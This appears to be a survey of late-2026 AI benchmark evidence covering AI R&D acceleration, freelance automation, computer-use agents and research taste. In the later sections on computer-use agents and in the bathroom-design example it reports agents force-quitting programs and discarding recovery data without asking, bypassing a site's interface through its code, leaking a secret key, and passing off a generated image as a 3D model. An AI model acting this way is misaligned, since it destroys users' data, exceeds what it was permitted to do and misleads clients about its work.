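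Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 the following month, it reported a score of 49.1%, the highest in its comparison. Skilled programmers might also fall well short of 100%, since METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written changes they reviewed, so the score doesn't mean the model is half as good as a professional. Software grades the tasks, so developers can also train models on similar ones, and scores may rise quickly without any new way of learning.

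### Progress inside Anthropic

Engineers at AI companies use stronger models than the public does, and METR has studied the effect at Anthropic. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. The report's main estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts because of this estimate.

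The public evidence is an index of benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that this index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4, which METR suggests may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. The acceleration is also easier to see from inside Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), someone looking only at public models could still argue that there was a single jump at Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace.

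METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, doubts that it carries over to more complex work. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster, so outsiders must take much of the conclusion on trust. However, METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of the models, and it was free to publish its main conclusions.

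Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that researchers must be working far more than twice as fast for this to happen. Progress comes from better algorithms, growing at a rate $s$, and from more training computing, growing at a rate $c$. If AI doubles the total without adding computing, the algorithms have to improve faster by a factor of

$$\frac{2(s+c)-c}{s}=2+\frac{c}{s}$$

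This factor is 2.5 if $c$ is half of $s$, and 3 if they are equal. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so labour has to rise by the square of that factor, or about six to nine times. Cotra then allows for ideas getting harder to find and settles on roughly ten times. Informal reports from Anthropic's staff put it at about 12.

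The direction of the result is hard to dispute, but its size depends heavily on the input. If AI makes progress only 1.7 times as fast, as Lifland and colleagues assume, the same calculation gives about four to six times. At 1.2 times, near the bottom of METR's range, it gives about two. The staff's impressions are weak evidence, because METR found in early 2025 that open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI, which surprised both METR and other experts.

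METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI, while Cotra read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already met it. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

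None of this measures what the models would achieve without the staff. Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up to living ten days for every day that passes for everyone else, and in that comparison a person is still deciding what to do.

### Research engineering with and without people

Research engineering includes training models, speeding up training and reproducing other people's results. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours of working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. METR randomly assigned each of them to use Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8. Random assignment makes this better evidence than surveys, but it comes from a single task whose result can be measured by timing. The pilot also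 compared people using two models, so it doesn't show how either model would do alone or how people would do without them.

Direct comparisons of agents and experts tested older models. On RE-Bench, agents scored higher than experts when both had two hours, but lower when both had 32. An agent's score levels off if the agent runs out of good ideas or can't build on earlier results, while a person keeps improving. Newer models have far longer time horizons, so experts would very probably now need more than 32 hours to overtake agents, though longer horizons don't guarantee this.

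In the longest documented unattended runs, two large software projects by Redwood Research, agents did months of easily checked work from a short written brief. The same setup got far less done on a research task that needed good ideas. The size of the job was evidently much less of an obstacle than the difficulty of judging progress, which suggests that forgetting was not the main cause of the agents' difficulties in these cases.

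### Horizons on real work

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam, a critic of forecasts based on METR's chart, compares the chart with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's use of AI. For the 80% horizon, the length of task that models finish 80% of the time, METR-style estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

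The ratios are less certain than they look because Naam's comparison figures are horizons reconstructed from an index of general capability, not METR's measurements, and the error in that conversion carries over into the ratios. METR has also said that it expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, so a 33-fold difference is consistent with its view. Naam's main point still holds. Someone who hears that AI can do a week's work will probably picture their own week, but for many ordinary jobs inside the companies that build these models, AI can reliably do only much shorter tasks.

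Epoch AI tested six models on its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, although the two models in the title lead its capabilities index. This is a harder baseline than METR's outside testers, because employees know the organisation and the people who will read the work.

### What still fails

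Benchmarks specify the task for the model, but in a real workplace, as Lee notes, it may be unclear what needs doing, and the goal may change along the way. Part of the difficulty is missing context. A practitioner remembers last month's conversation with the client, and an agent with the same records might do as well, which would support the memory view. But training is also part of the problem. A program can grade a task only if somebody has already decided what counts as success, so a model that learns from such tasks gets no practice at deciding it. A longer memory wouldn't fix this, which favours the learning-signal view.

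Upkeep is the later work of maintaining and changing the code. A change can pass every test today and still make the code slower to modify next year, and the model gets no score for that slowdown in time to learn from it. This again supports the learning-signal view. The delay can be partly overcome, because a maintainer's verdict on a change comes within days and partly predicts how hard the code will be to maintain. Code quality improved between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which suggests that developers can train for upkeep, so this is the failure here most likely to be fixed soon.

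Design work that takes months is the hardest to judge. In its November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers considered none of them useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told MIT Technology Review he wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. These failures could come from a lack of feedback, since a poor design may take months to show its faults, or from an inability to foresee consequences, as LeCun and Sutton would expect. They could also come from early design mistakes that go unnoticed and compound.

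An experiment could tell these apart by giving agents quick expert feedback on their designs. If the agents improved fast, that would mean they had lacked such feedback. A human baseline would be harder to arrange. Lee observes that managers struggle to judge how well people do on projects lasting weeks or months. A fair baseline for a six-month design would therefore need several teams to build the same system, and someone to maintain every version long enough to see which design held up.

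## Paid projects outside software

Freelancers sell animations, floor plans, jewellery designs, edited sound and much else besides code. No program can tell whether a client would pay for an engagement ring, so people have to judge AI's attempts at this kind of work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) introduced the best-known test, in which AI agents attempt 240 real freelance projects and human judges decide whether a client would accept the results. The highest share of projects judged acceptable rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 41.3% by November 2026.

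### Real commissions

The researchers hired 358 freelancers through Upwork, an online marketplace, and paid an average of $41 for each sample of past work. The freelancers had worked an average of 2,341 hours on Upwork. After adding a few dozen projects from elsewhere and discarding many unsuitable ones, the researchers had 240. Each has a brief, the files needed to do the job, and the work the professional delivered. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few took over 100 hours and cost over $10,000, which raises the averages to 28.9 hours and about $633. In total the projects represent over 6,000 hours of work, worth about $144,000.

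The Remote Labor Index (RLI) includes projects from 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, including video, graphic design, architecture and audio. It excludes work that requires client contact or teamwork, which probably makes it easier than freelancing as a whole. It also excludes content writing, because models could already do many of those jobs, and this makes it harder. So an automation rate of 40% doesn't mean that AI can do 40% of freelance work, let alone 40% of jobs.

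GPT-5.2 completed 2.5% of the projects in the *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, according to Scale Labs' official leaderboard, while GPT-5.2 Pro matched or beat the professional on about three-quarters of GDPval's office tasks. The choice of projects also helps explain this gap, since GDPval is mostly research, writing and administration, while the RLI is mostly drawings, 3D models, video and sound.

For each project, three people compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. Projects accepted by a majority count towards the automation rate. The researchers first tried detailed rubrics, but a design could satisfy every item and still look amateurish. Judges spent about 11 minutes on each comparison and agreed 94.4% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI improves, because most of its work in 2025 had glaring errors.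 The high scores of late 2026 may therefore be less reliable than the low ones of 2025.

The professional's work sets the standard, so it scores 100% by definition. No second freelancer attempted the same briefs, but a second jeweller or architect would presumably score below 100%, as the human programmers did when METR's maintainers reviewed their code. The gap between models and professionals is therefore probably smaller than the distance from a model's score to 100%.

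### From 2.5% to 41.3%

| Results published | Model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
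| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The last column is calculated from the percentages. The July figures come from *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that runs the index with the data company Scale AI. The November figures come from comparisons Anthropic published with Fable 5.2, as reported in Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026).

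Some reports give Fable 5 a score of 16.1%. Judges could evaluate only 218 of the 240 projects before the US government restricted access to the model, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. A score of 16.1% on 218 projects is 35 successes, and the later score of 15.8% on 240 projects is 38. The two scores would be consistent if Fable 5 had completed three of the 22 missing projects.

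With 240 projects, a score near 41% has a standard error of about three percentage points. Opus 5.5 and Astra differ by one project, so their order is not meaningful, but Fable 5.2's lead over both is far too large to be due to chance.

The set-up changed along with the models. The one-hour runs of 2025 cost $2.34 on average, while the July agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, a graphics processor if they needed one, and a second agent that criticised the work before delivery. The budget was $50 a project, or $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 had much the same set-up apart from the budget, and one scored more than twice as high as the other, so a good part of the rise must come from the models. Measuring how much would require running an older model in the new set-up.

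Hinchcliffe estimates that the score has doubled about every three months. That pace can't last, because one more doubling would bring the score to 83% and a second would take it past 100%.

### A bathroom and six furniture layouts

One client wanted a bathroom redesigned and an apartment furnished. The agent receives a scan of the official property plan, which gives room numbers and areas in metric units, along with photographs of the bathroom and some extra measurements. The brief asks for:

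- three bathroom designs with a wall-hung toilet in a set position, each with at least three realistic images, a board of materials and the 3D model behind the images;
- six furniture layouts, with dimensions in feet and inches;
- separate plans of the lighting, electrical equipment, floor finishes and toilet installation for whichever layout the designer thinks best;
- a clean digital tracing of the scanned plan, to scale.

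The professional delivered a package that a client would accept. No single item is very hard to produce, but they all have to be consistent with one another. If a wall is ten centimetres out of place in the tracing, it will be wrong in all six layouts, and a wardrobe chosen from those layouts may not fit in the room.

In 2025, AI models often produced floor plans that didn't match the sketches, and a house would change its appearance from one view to the next. By July the plans were more accurate and the 3D models more detailed, and Fable 5's were the best. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator. Its actual 3D model was a misshapen block without textures, which a client who opened only the picture would miss.

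Another client had an engagement ring with a rectangular, emerald-cut stone and wanted to see it with a marquise, a long oval with a point at each end. The job was to make a new 3D model and realistic images in rose and yellow gold. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier attempts, but the prongs that hold the stone were crude and rounded. Jewellers often use V-shaped prongs to cover the points of a marquise, which chip easily. The Center for AI Safety says a client would not have accepted Fable 5's ring or its bathroom.

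Mazeika and colleagues also sorted the judges' reasons for rejecting work in about 400 evaluations. Poor quality affected 45.6% of the deliverables, and 35.7% had missing parts, including a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. Corrupt or unusable files affected 17.6%, and inconsistencies between files affected 14.8%. Some deliverables had several faults. A better harness can catch an empty file or a short video, but it is much less clear that it could teach a model what a good prong looks like.

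### What a client would save

A client who tries an AI first and hires a freelancer only if the result is bad pays for the AI's run, $a$, and for checking the result, $k$. If the freelancer charges $H$ and the AI succeeds with probability $q$, this saves money on average when

$$qH > a+k$$

For a $200 project, the run and the checking together have to cost less than $32 at Fable 5's success rate, or $83 at Fable 5.2's. These limits assume that the AI is as likely to succeed at a $200 project as at any other, and that the client can recognise bad work, which for GPT-5.5 required opening the 3D file.

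Mazeika and colleagues measure savings by what they call autoflation, the fall in the cost of completing all 240 projects by the cheapest successful method. It includes the cost of an AI run only when the run succeeds. A real client also pays for failed runs and for checking the work, so autoflation overstates what AI saves.

### Long projects were no harder than short ones

When the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how many hours the professional had needed, the July models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer.

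This differs sharply from software, where success falls as tasks get longer. If Fable 5 followed METR's curve with a slope of 1 and succeeded on 16% of projects of median length (11.5 hours), it would finish about 69% of one-hour projects and 2% of hundred-hour projects.

Prices in the 2025 results also suggest that Manus's successes were not especially short jobs. The six projects it completed were worth $1,720 in total, or about $287 each, which is more than the median project, and price and working time are closely correlated in the RLI. However, six projects is a tiny sample.

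This is probably because the hours a job takes a person are a poor measure of how hard it is for a model. The Center for AI Safety gives transcribing music and playtesting a real-time game as jobs that are quick for a professional and that models fail. Digital art and coding can take a person hours, and models finish some of that work in minutes. An image generator, for example, skips the drawing that takes up much of an illustrator's time. The July agents used graphical programs by taking a screenshot, clicking or typing, and then taking another screenshot, which makes playtesting difficult because a fast game keeps moving between screenshots.

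This is evidence against the memory view, because an agent that lost track of its work should do worst on the longest jobs, and these agents didn't.

Working times are available for only 84% of the projects, or about 200. If those are split by working time into five equal groups, Fable 5 has about six successes in each, and the standard error of each group's success rate is about six percentage points. A gentle decline in success on longer projects could go undetected, but a fall from 69% to 2% would be visible.

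Pooling different kinds of work could also hide a decline in success on longer projects. Suppose a model succeeds at 40% of ten-hour illustrations and 30% of forty-hour ones, and at 4% of one-hour transcriptions and 2% of four-hour ones. It does worse on the longer jobs of each kind, but across both kinds combined, long jobs succeed far more often than short ones. Comparing long and short projects within one kind of work would show whether success declines with length.

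I think the best reply is that the RLI leaves out work that depends on knowing the client. For example, a freelancer on a fifth commission for the same client knows that the client hates grey and always asks for one more revision. In the RLI, each brief and its files contain everything needed for the job, and work that requires dealing with the client is excluded. Forgetting is therefore unlikely to explain the failures on these projects, but it may still matter in a job that lasts for months.

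### Which explanations fit better

The data view fits these results fairly well. In 2025 the successes included logos, adverts, sound effects, separating a singer's voice from the backing, written reports and interactive charts. For most of these, the client needs only the finished file, and many finished examples are online. Architecture and jewellery clients also need the working file behind the picture, and people publish pictures of rings far more often than 3D models of them.

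The learning-signal view is harder to apply. No program can reliably score a ring, which fits the failures, but no program can reliably score a logo either, and models were making acceptable logos in 2025. The best score also rose from 15.8% to 41.3% in four months on work that people have to judge. A supporter could say that developers had found some way to score it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) mentions improvements in coding, reasoning and vision, which doesn't settle whether they had. The rise better supports the view that nothing in particular is missing.

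### When the brief is incomplete

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, where part of the job is finding out what the job requires. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Anson Ho, a senior researcher, tried in February to hand some of his tasks to AI, which failed all of them. He forecast that this would change by the end of the decade. Epoch AI then collected tasks that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded models on them.

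By October the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. This score includes partial credit, so it isn't comparable with the automation rate, and Astra completed only 20.8% of the RLI's projects. A model can earn two-thirds of the points on every task without producing any work an employer would use. That seems to be roughly what happened, since no model in Hong's test met the standard for employees. Giving the agents a folder of the staff's past projects and rerunning the tasks would be an easy way to test how many of the missing points come from not knowing how Epoch AI works.

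## Operating desktop and web software

Most office work happens in browsers, spreadsheets and chat programs. Computer-use agents operate these programs through the screen, as a person would. On short tasks, they were far behind people in 2024 and ahead of the usual human baseline in March 2026. But even the best agents finish fewer than half of the jobs that take a person an hour or two.

### A picture, a click, another picture

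The harness sends the model a screenshot. The model works out what the screenshot shows and chooses an action, such as clicking 840 pixels across and 312 down, typing a line of text or pressing a keyboard shortcut. The harness carries out the action, waits a few seconds for the program to respond and sends a new screenshot. The cycle repeats until the model reports that the job is finished or reaches a step limit.

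The model doesn't see what happens between screenshots, so it may miss a warning that appears for two seconds and vanishes. Some harnesses let the model send several actions at once, so it can fill in several form fields before the next screenshot. This saves time, but if the first click lands in the wrong field, the text goes there too. Many agents can also open a terminal and write code, which sometimes completes the task without any clicking.

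### Two-minute tasks

*OSWorld*, a 2024 benchmark from XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong, has 369 tasks in ordinary programs such as LibreOffice, Chrome and Thunderbird. A script checks the result, and a typical task takes a person about two minutes. People completed 72.36% of the tasks, while the best model completed 12.24%. The models mostly had trouble finding the right place to click and lacked enough knowledge of how the programs worked.

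OSWorld-Verified is a 2025 corrected version of the OSWorld benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 75% on it in March 2026, according to Future Humanism (2026), a website about AI. By June, Claude Fable 5 had reached 85.0% and Claude Mythos Preview 85.4% (R&D World, 2026). In Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results, scores under the same 100-step limit rose from 35.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in July 2025 to 62.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that October and 86.0% for Fable 5 in August 2026.

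The step limit matters as well as the model. Sonnet 4.5 scored only 42.9% when it had 15 steps.

The human baseline is less reliable than the models' scores. XLANG Lab measured it on the original tasks, and people might do better on the corrected ones. It also seems low for tasks that take two minutes, so someone who used these programs every day would probably beat it. Models clearly outscore the people XLANG Lab tested, but it is less clear that they outperform skilled practitioners.

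The learning-signal view predicts this kind of progress, since the tasks are short and a script can check them. The data view can also explain it, because companies were building practice environments for office software over the same period.

### Jobs that take an hour or two

*OSWORLD 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) has 108 tasks that are much longer than the original ones. The median human time is about 1.6 hours, and Claude Opus 4.7 needed 318 tool calls on average, compared with about 30 on the original tasks. The tasks run on desktop programs and copies of 31 websites, including email, banking and team chat. In some, new messages change the requirements while the agent is working. In others, the agent has to ask a simulated user for something missing.

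One task is to claim expenses for a conference and a talk. The agent has to read the employer's travel policy, find the receipts in an inbox, compare them with bank charges, and look up the claimant's employee number in an old expense report. Then it has to assemble three documents as evidence and fill in and submit the form. In one run, the agent took 493 steps and earned 76% of the marks. It lost marks for getting some details of the daily allowance wrong and leaving out a few images.

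In June 2026 the best configuration, Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest reasoning setting, finished 20.6% of the jobs and had a partial score of 54.8%. Yuan and colleagues don't give a human success rate, so the size of the gap with skilled people is unknown. Two people completed each job to check that it was possible. But people failed more than a quarter of the original two-minute tasks, so they would presumably finish well under 100% of these longer jobs. The median of 1.6 hours comes from estimates by annotators, who learned the specialised programs mostly from tutorials, manuals and trying them out, so professionals might be faster.

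### Finished jobs and partial credit

Each OSWorld 2.0 job has about 27 checkpoints, and an agent's partial score is usually far higher than the share of jobs it finishes. The two measures are easy to confuse, and sources differ in which they report. Epoch AI charts the share of jobs finished, while Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) lists only partial scores.

In August, Simular, which helped build the OSWorld 2.0 benchmark, reported a partial score of 73% for its agent Sai. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark*, called this a success rate and concluded that AI could handle roughly three-quarters of the tasks without human intervention. But Sai completed 28.25% of the tasks, according to Steel.dev, which collects benchmark results.

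The figures below come from Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard, Steel.dev and OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra.

| Model or agent | Jobs finished | Partial score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | Standard |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | Standard |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | Standard |
| Sai | 28.3% | 73.0% | Run by Simular |
| Claude Opus 5, lower entry | 31.4% | 68.3% | Standard |
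| Claude Opus 5, higher entry | 44.3% | 77.7% | Standard |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Run by Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 72.6% | Run by OpenAI, only jobs that need no internet |

Snorkel AI lists Opus 5 twice at the same reasoning setting. The higher score, 44.33%, matches 43 out of 97 jobs but no whole number out of 108. Unless it is an average of several runs, eleven jobs may be missing. If Opus 5 had failed all eleven, its score would be 39.8%. The best models therefore probably finish between 30% and 45% of the jobs, up to about twice the June figure.

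Snorkel AI's table doesn't include the newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, but they lead its separate table for Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, with pass rates of 47.5% and 46.9%. In July the best result on that test was 26.2%, according to Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026), though the test has since had a new version. Only about a third of the test's public tasks rely mainly on graphical software, so its results are weaker evidence of how well models operate software.

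Some recorded failures are grading errors. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Qian (2026) audited 150 failed runs from five other benchmarks and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong, usually because the grader rejected a valid result. If graders rejected valid results at the same rate here (10.7% of failures), a model that scored 44% should have scored about 50%. Yuan and colleagues checked for such errors before releasing the benchmark, so the true correction is probably smaller.

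### How the agents fail

Yuan and colleagues attribute few of the failures to basic clicking and coding. Qian also found that agents failed more often at planning and checking than at clicking and typing. The agents usually know how to do each step but lose track of the job as a whole.

The expenses claim is the clearest case of lost constraints. The agent read the policy at step 9, filled in the form from step 290 onwards and submitted it at step 492. By then, exact details had dropped out of its reasoning, the only place it had kept them. This fits the memory view, and showing the agent the policy again just before it fills in the form would be a good test of it.

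Agents also miss updates that arrive while they work. In one job, an accountant's agent fills in purchase orders while the manager posts changes in the team chat. One message allows an exception for a camera, and a later one raises the hardware limit from $1,000 to $2,000 and changes the approved supplier. Opus 4.7 kept the workbook in order but missed one approval. Better memory doesn't help when an agent never reads a message. The cause may be a lack of practice at jobs that change midway, which would support the data view. But Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each finished three of the ten jobs of this kind, which is higher than their overall rates, so such jobs may not be unusually hard.

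Some agents guess when they should ask. In one case, a student applying for a visa document needs to show $18,000, but the bank certificate shows only $12,000. Weaker models submitted the application anyway. Opus 4.7 stopped and asked for a new certificate, then questioned the replacement because its details looked suspicious. Guessing fits the learning-signal view, because training that rewards only finished tasks does little to teach a model to stop and ask. Developers seem able to train this behavior away. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra asks questions when the answer could change the outcome, and continues with other parts of the work while it waits.

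Skipped checks are more common. Agents spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from mistakes and repairing them. In about 80% of runs, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 stopped while important work remained or without checking the result enough, according to labels that GPT-5.5 assigned and people verified. One user who was afraid of spiders wanted them blacked out of a game video. The agent used commands to confirm that the new video had the right length and number of frames, but it missed that at one point it had covered the right side of the picture when the spider was on the left. This partly fits the learning-signal view, but the agent also had trouble locating the spider.

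Hidden state is information that the instructions leave out, so the agent must work out where to find it, such as the employee number in the old expense report. A new employee would ask a colleague where to look, and nobody would write the answer down, so the data view fits. Yuan and colleagues count hidden state among the hardest problems, but the average scores don't support that. Opus 4.7 had a partial score of 50.4% on jobs with hidden state, 43.9% on jobs that need visual precision, and about 49% overall. The researchers relied mainly on reading the runs to see what blocked the agent, which is better evidence of causes than averages. Still, the averages suggest that poor vision is at least as big a problem.

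Agents also fail when the screen changes before they can act on what they saw. On a hotel booking site, an advert kept moving before the agent could click its close button. Faster models would help, as would models that watch the screen continuously or predict where the advert will go, but more data, better scores and longer memory would do little. A model that predicts the advert's movement is close to LeCun's idea of a world model.

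### Whether length is the problem

The agents did worse on longer jobs, as in software but not in the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects. Opus 4.7 finished 20% of jobs that should take a person under 45 minutes, 19% of those between 45 and 90 minutes, and 17% of those between 90 and 137 minutes. Its rate fell to 5% for jobs of up to 163 minutes and to zero for longer ones. GPT-5.5 showed nearly the same pattern.

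If errors came at a constant rate, an agent that finished 20% of half-hour jobs would finish about 4% of one-hour jobs ($0.2^2$), but Opus 4.7 did almost as well on the one-hour jobs as on the half-hour ones. Up to about two hours, success seems to depend more on which job it is than on how long it takes. The drop after that could be due to forgetting, but there were only about 20 jobs in each group, and the longest jobs may also be harder in other ways.

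Jobs that are quick for people can still be hard for agents. Across five models, only 11% of the jobs that should take a person under half an hour were easy for agents, and 44% were hard. Some need quick reactions, and others require watching a video to check whether it is right.

Giving the agent more steps did little to help it finish jobs. When Opus 4.7 had 500 steps instead of 300, its partial score rose from 39.8% to 49.1%, but the share of jobs it finished rose only from 13.0% to 13.9%.

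### Going around the interface

Agents often avoid the visible interface. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and direct calls to programs, while Opus 4.7 divided its effort about equally between these and the interface. On the hotel site, GPT-5.5 dealt with the moving advert by reading the site's code, finding hidden commands and writing the address of the checkout page by hand, and it earned full marks.

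The visible interface often has safeguards that are missing when an agent bypasses it, although for many jobs the client won't care which method the agent used. In one job, GPT-5.5 repeatedly force-quit LibreOffice, then discarded the recovery data the program offered, without asking the user. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got full marks for a coding project even though it had published a secret key with the code. A careful employer would reject that work, so even the completion rate can overstate how much of the work is acceptable.

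Steelman Labs argues that working around the interface won't carry over to the messy software people use, and calls larger models and more computing a dead end. Its main evidence was the 20.6% completion rate, but the best rate has risen considerably since July. It may still be right about how agents get their results. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) scored agents on more than 2,800 intermediate goals and checked its AI graders against human judgements. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7%, compared with 83.4% when only the final result counted. One possible reason is that agents sometimes reach the right result without doing the steps a person would.

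Models are getting better at finding particular items on a screen. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests this, GPT-6 Astra scored 92.7%, up from 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reports that Astra's failure rate on computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour was 2.4%, compared with 22.0% for Sol.

### Speed, steps and cost

Agents used to take many more steps than people. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) recorded how people would do all 369 original tasks and compared 16 agents with those records. The best agent succeeded on 42.5% of the tasks but scored 17.4% on the strictest measure, which penalises wasted steps. If the penalty is proportional, its successful runs took about 2.4 times as many steps as a person would need.

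The number of steps a model takes is a poor guide to how long it needs, because it can make each decision in seconds. In OpenAI's simulations, Astra took about 40 minutes per job on the offline set, while GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75 minutes and got a lower partial score of 65.7%. Both were faster than the human median of 1.6 hours for the full set. But people usually finish the job in the time they take, and OpenAI hasn't said how many jobs Astra finished.

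An agent spends some of its time waiting for programs. In the June tests, the harness paused for three seconds after each action, or about 16 minutes over 318 actions.

The cost of each finished job depends heavily on how often the agent finishes. Opus 4.8 cost about $72 a job in June, or about $350 for each job it finished. Sai costs $15.70 a job, or about $56 for each finished one. A person paid $50 an hour would cost about $80 for a job of median length. Sai costs less than that, but the client also has to find out which 28% of the jobs it finished. If checking a job takes a $50-an-hour employee ten minutes, it adds about $8 a job, or $30 for each finished one, which brings Sai's total to about $85 for each finished job.

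## Choosing and judging research ideas

No script can check a research idea until someone has carried it out, which may take months. Research taste is the ability to make good choices before then, and it involves proposing ideas, judging proposals, and deciding which experiment to run next. Models are worse than researchers at judging proposals, and their own proposals tend to look better on paper than they turn out to be. But on tasks with quick, measurable results, the best model now chooses experiments better than the experts who tried the same tasks.

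### Judging proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures how often models agree with AI safety researchers about which of two research proposals is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to questions such as why defences that score well in tests fail against new attacks. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals on which one researcher was strongly confident and gave scores at least two points apart.

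Researchers from outside that discussion preferred the same proposal about 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 did so 60% of the time, the best result of any model. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to 50%, which is what guessing would achieve. Fable 5's share of the researchers' margin over guessing is therefore

$$\frac{60-50}{77-50}\approx 37\%$$

That share is very uncertain. With 92 pairs, a score of 60% has a standard error of about 5 points, so Fable 5's true rate could plausibly be between 50% and 70%, which is anywhere from none to three-quarters of the researchers' margin over chance. The researchers' 77% has a similar error, and the pairs aren't independent, because some proposals appear in as many as ten of them. Fable 5 fairly clearly trails the researchers, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

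Much of the shortfall seems to come from models' tendency to favour whichever proposal answers the question more directly, although the instructions tell them not to. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. In the other 18 pairs, both proposals answered the same question. Its overall score implies that it got only about four of these right, while guessing would get nine. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, models did 17 points better on those pairs.

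More reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored only 48% at its lowest effort setting, but no other model gained consistently. Showing models examples of researchers' preferences helped only some of them. Models often used the examples to work out which techniques a particular researcher liked instead of judging the ideas.

Nobody has carried out these proposals, so TASTE measures agreement with researchers, not whether the researchers were right. The researchers also agreed with one another much less often than the 77% figure suggests, because it covers only the clearest cases. Agreement was 53% before the discussions. Afterwards it was 68% where a researcher was strongly confident, but 42% where confidence was medium. Researchers had about ten minutes for each proposal, including discussion, and 17% of the disagreements arose because somebody had misread the text. Another 23% came from different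 expectations, such as how well a technique would work, which often only an experiment could settle.

The comparison also puts models at a disadvantage, because the researchers had discussed each proposal with a colleague and the models judged alone. It supports only the claim that researchers who have just discussed a proposal agree with each other more than a single model agrees with them.

Agreement with researchers is still a sensible target for a laboratory that wants a model to stand in for a researcher's feedback. Much safety research concerns future systems, so there may be no outcome to check against for years. Agreement is a worse target for training, because the model would also learn the researchers' mistakes, and there is direct evidence that experts misjudge proposals.

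### What happens when people carry out the ideas

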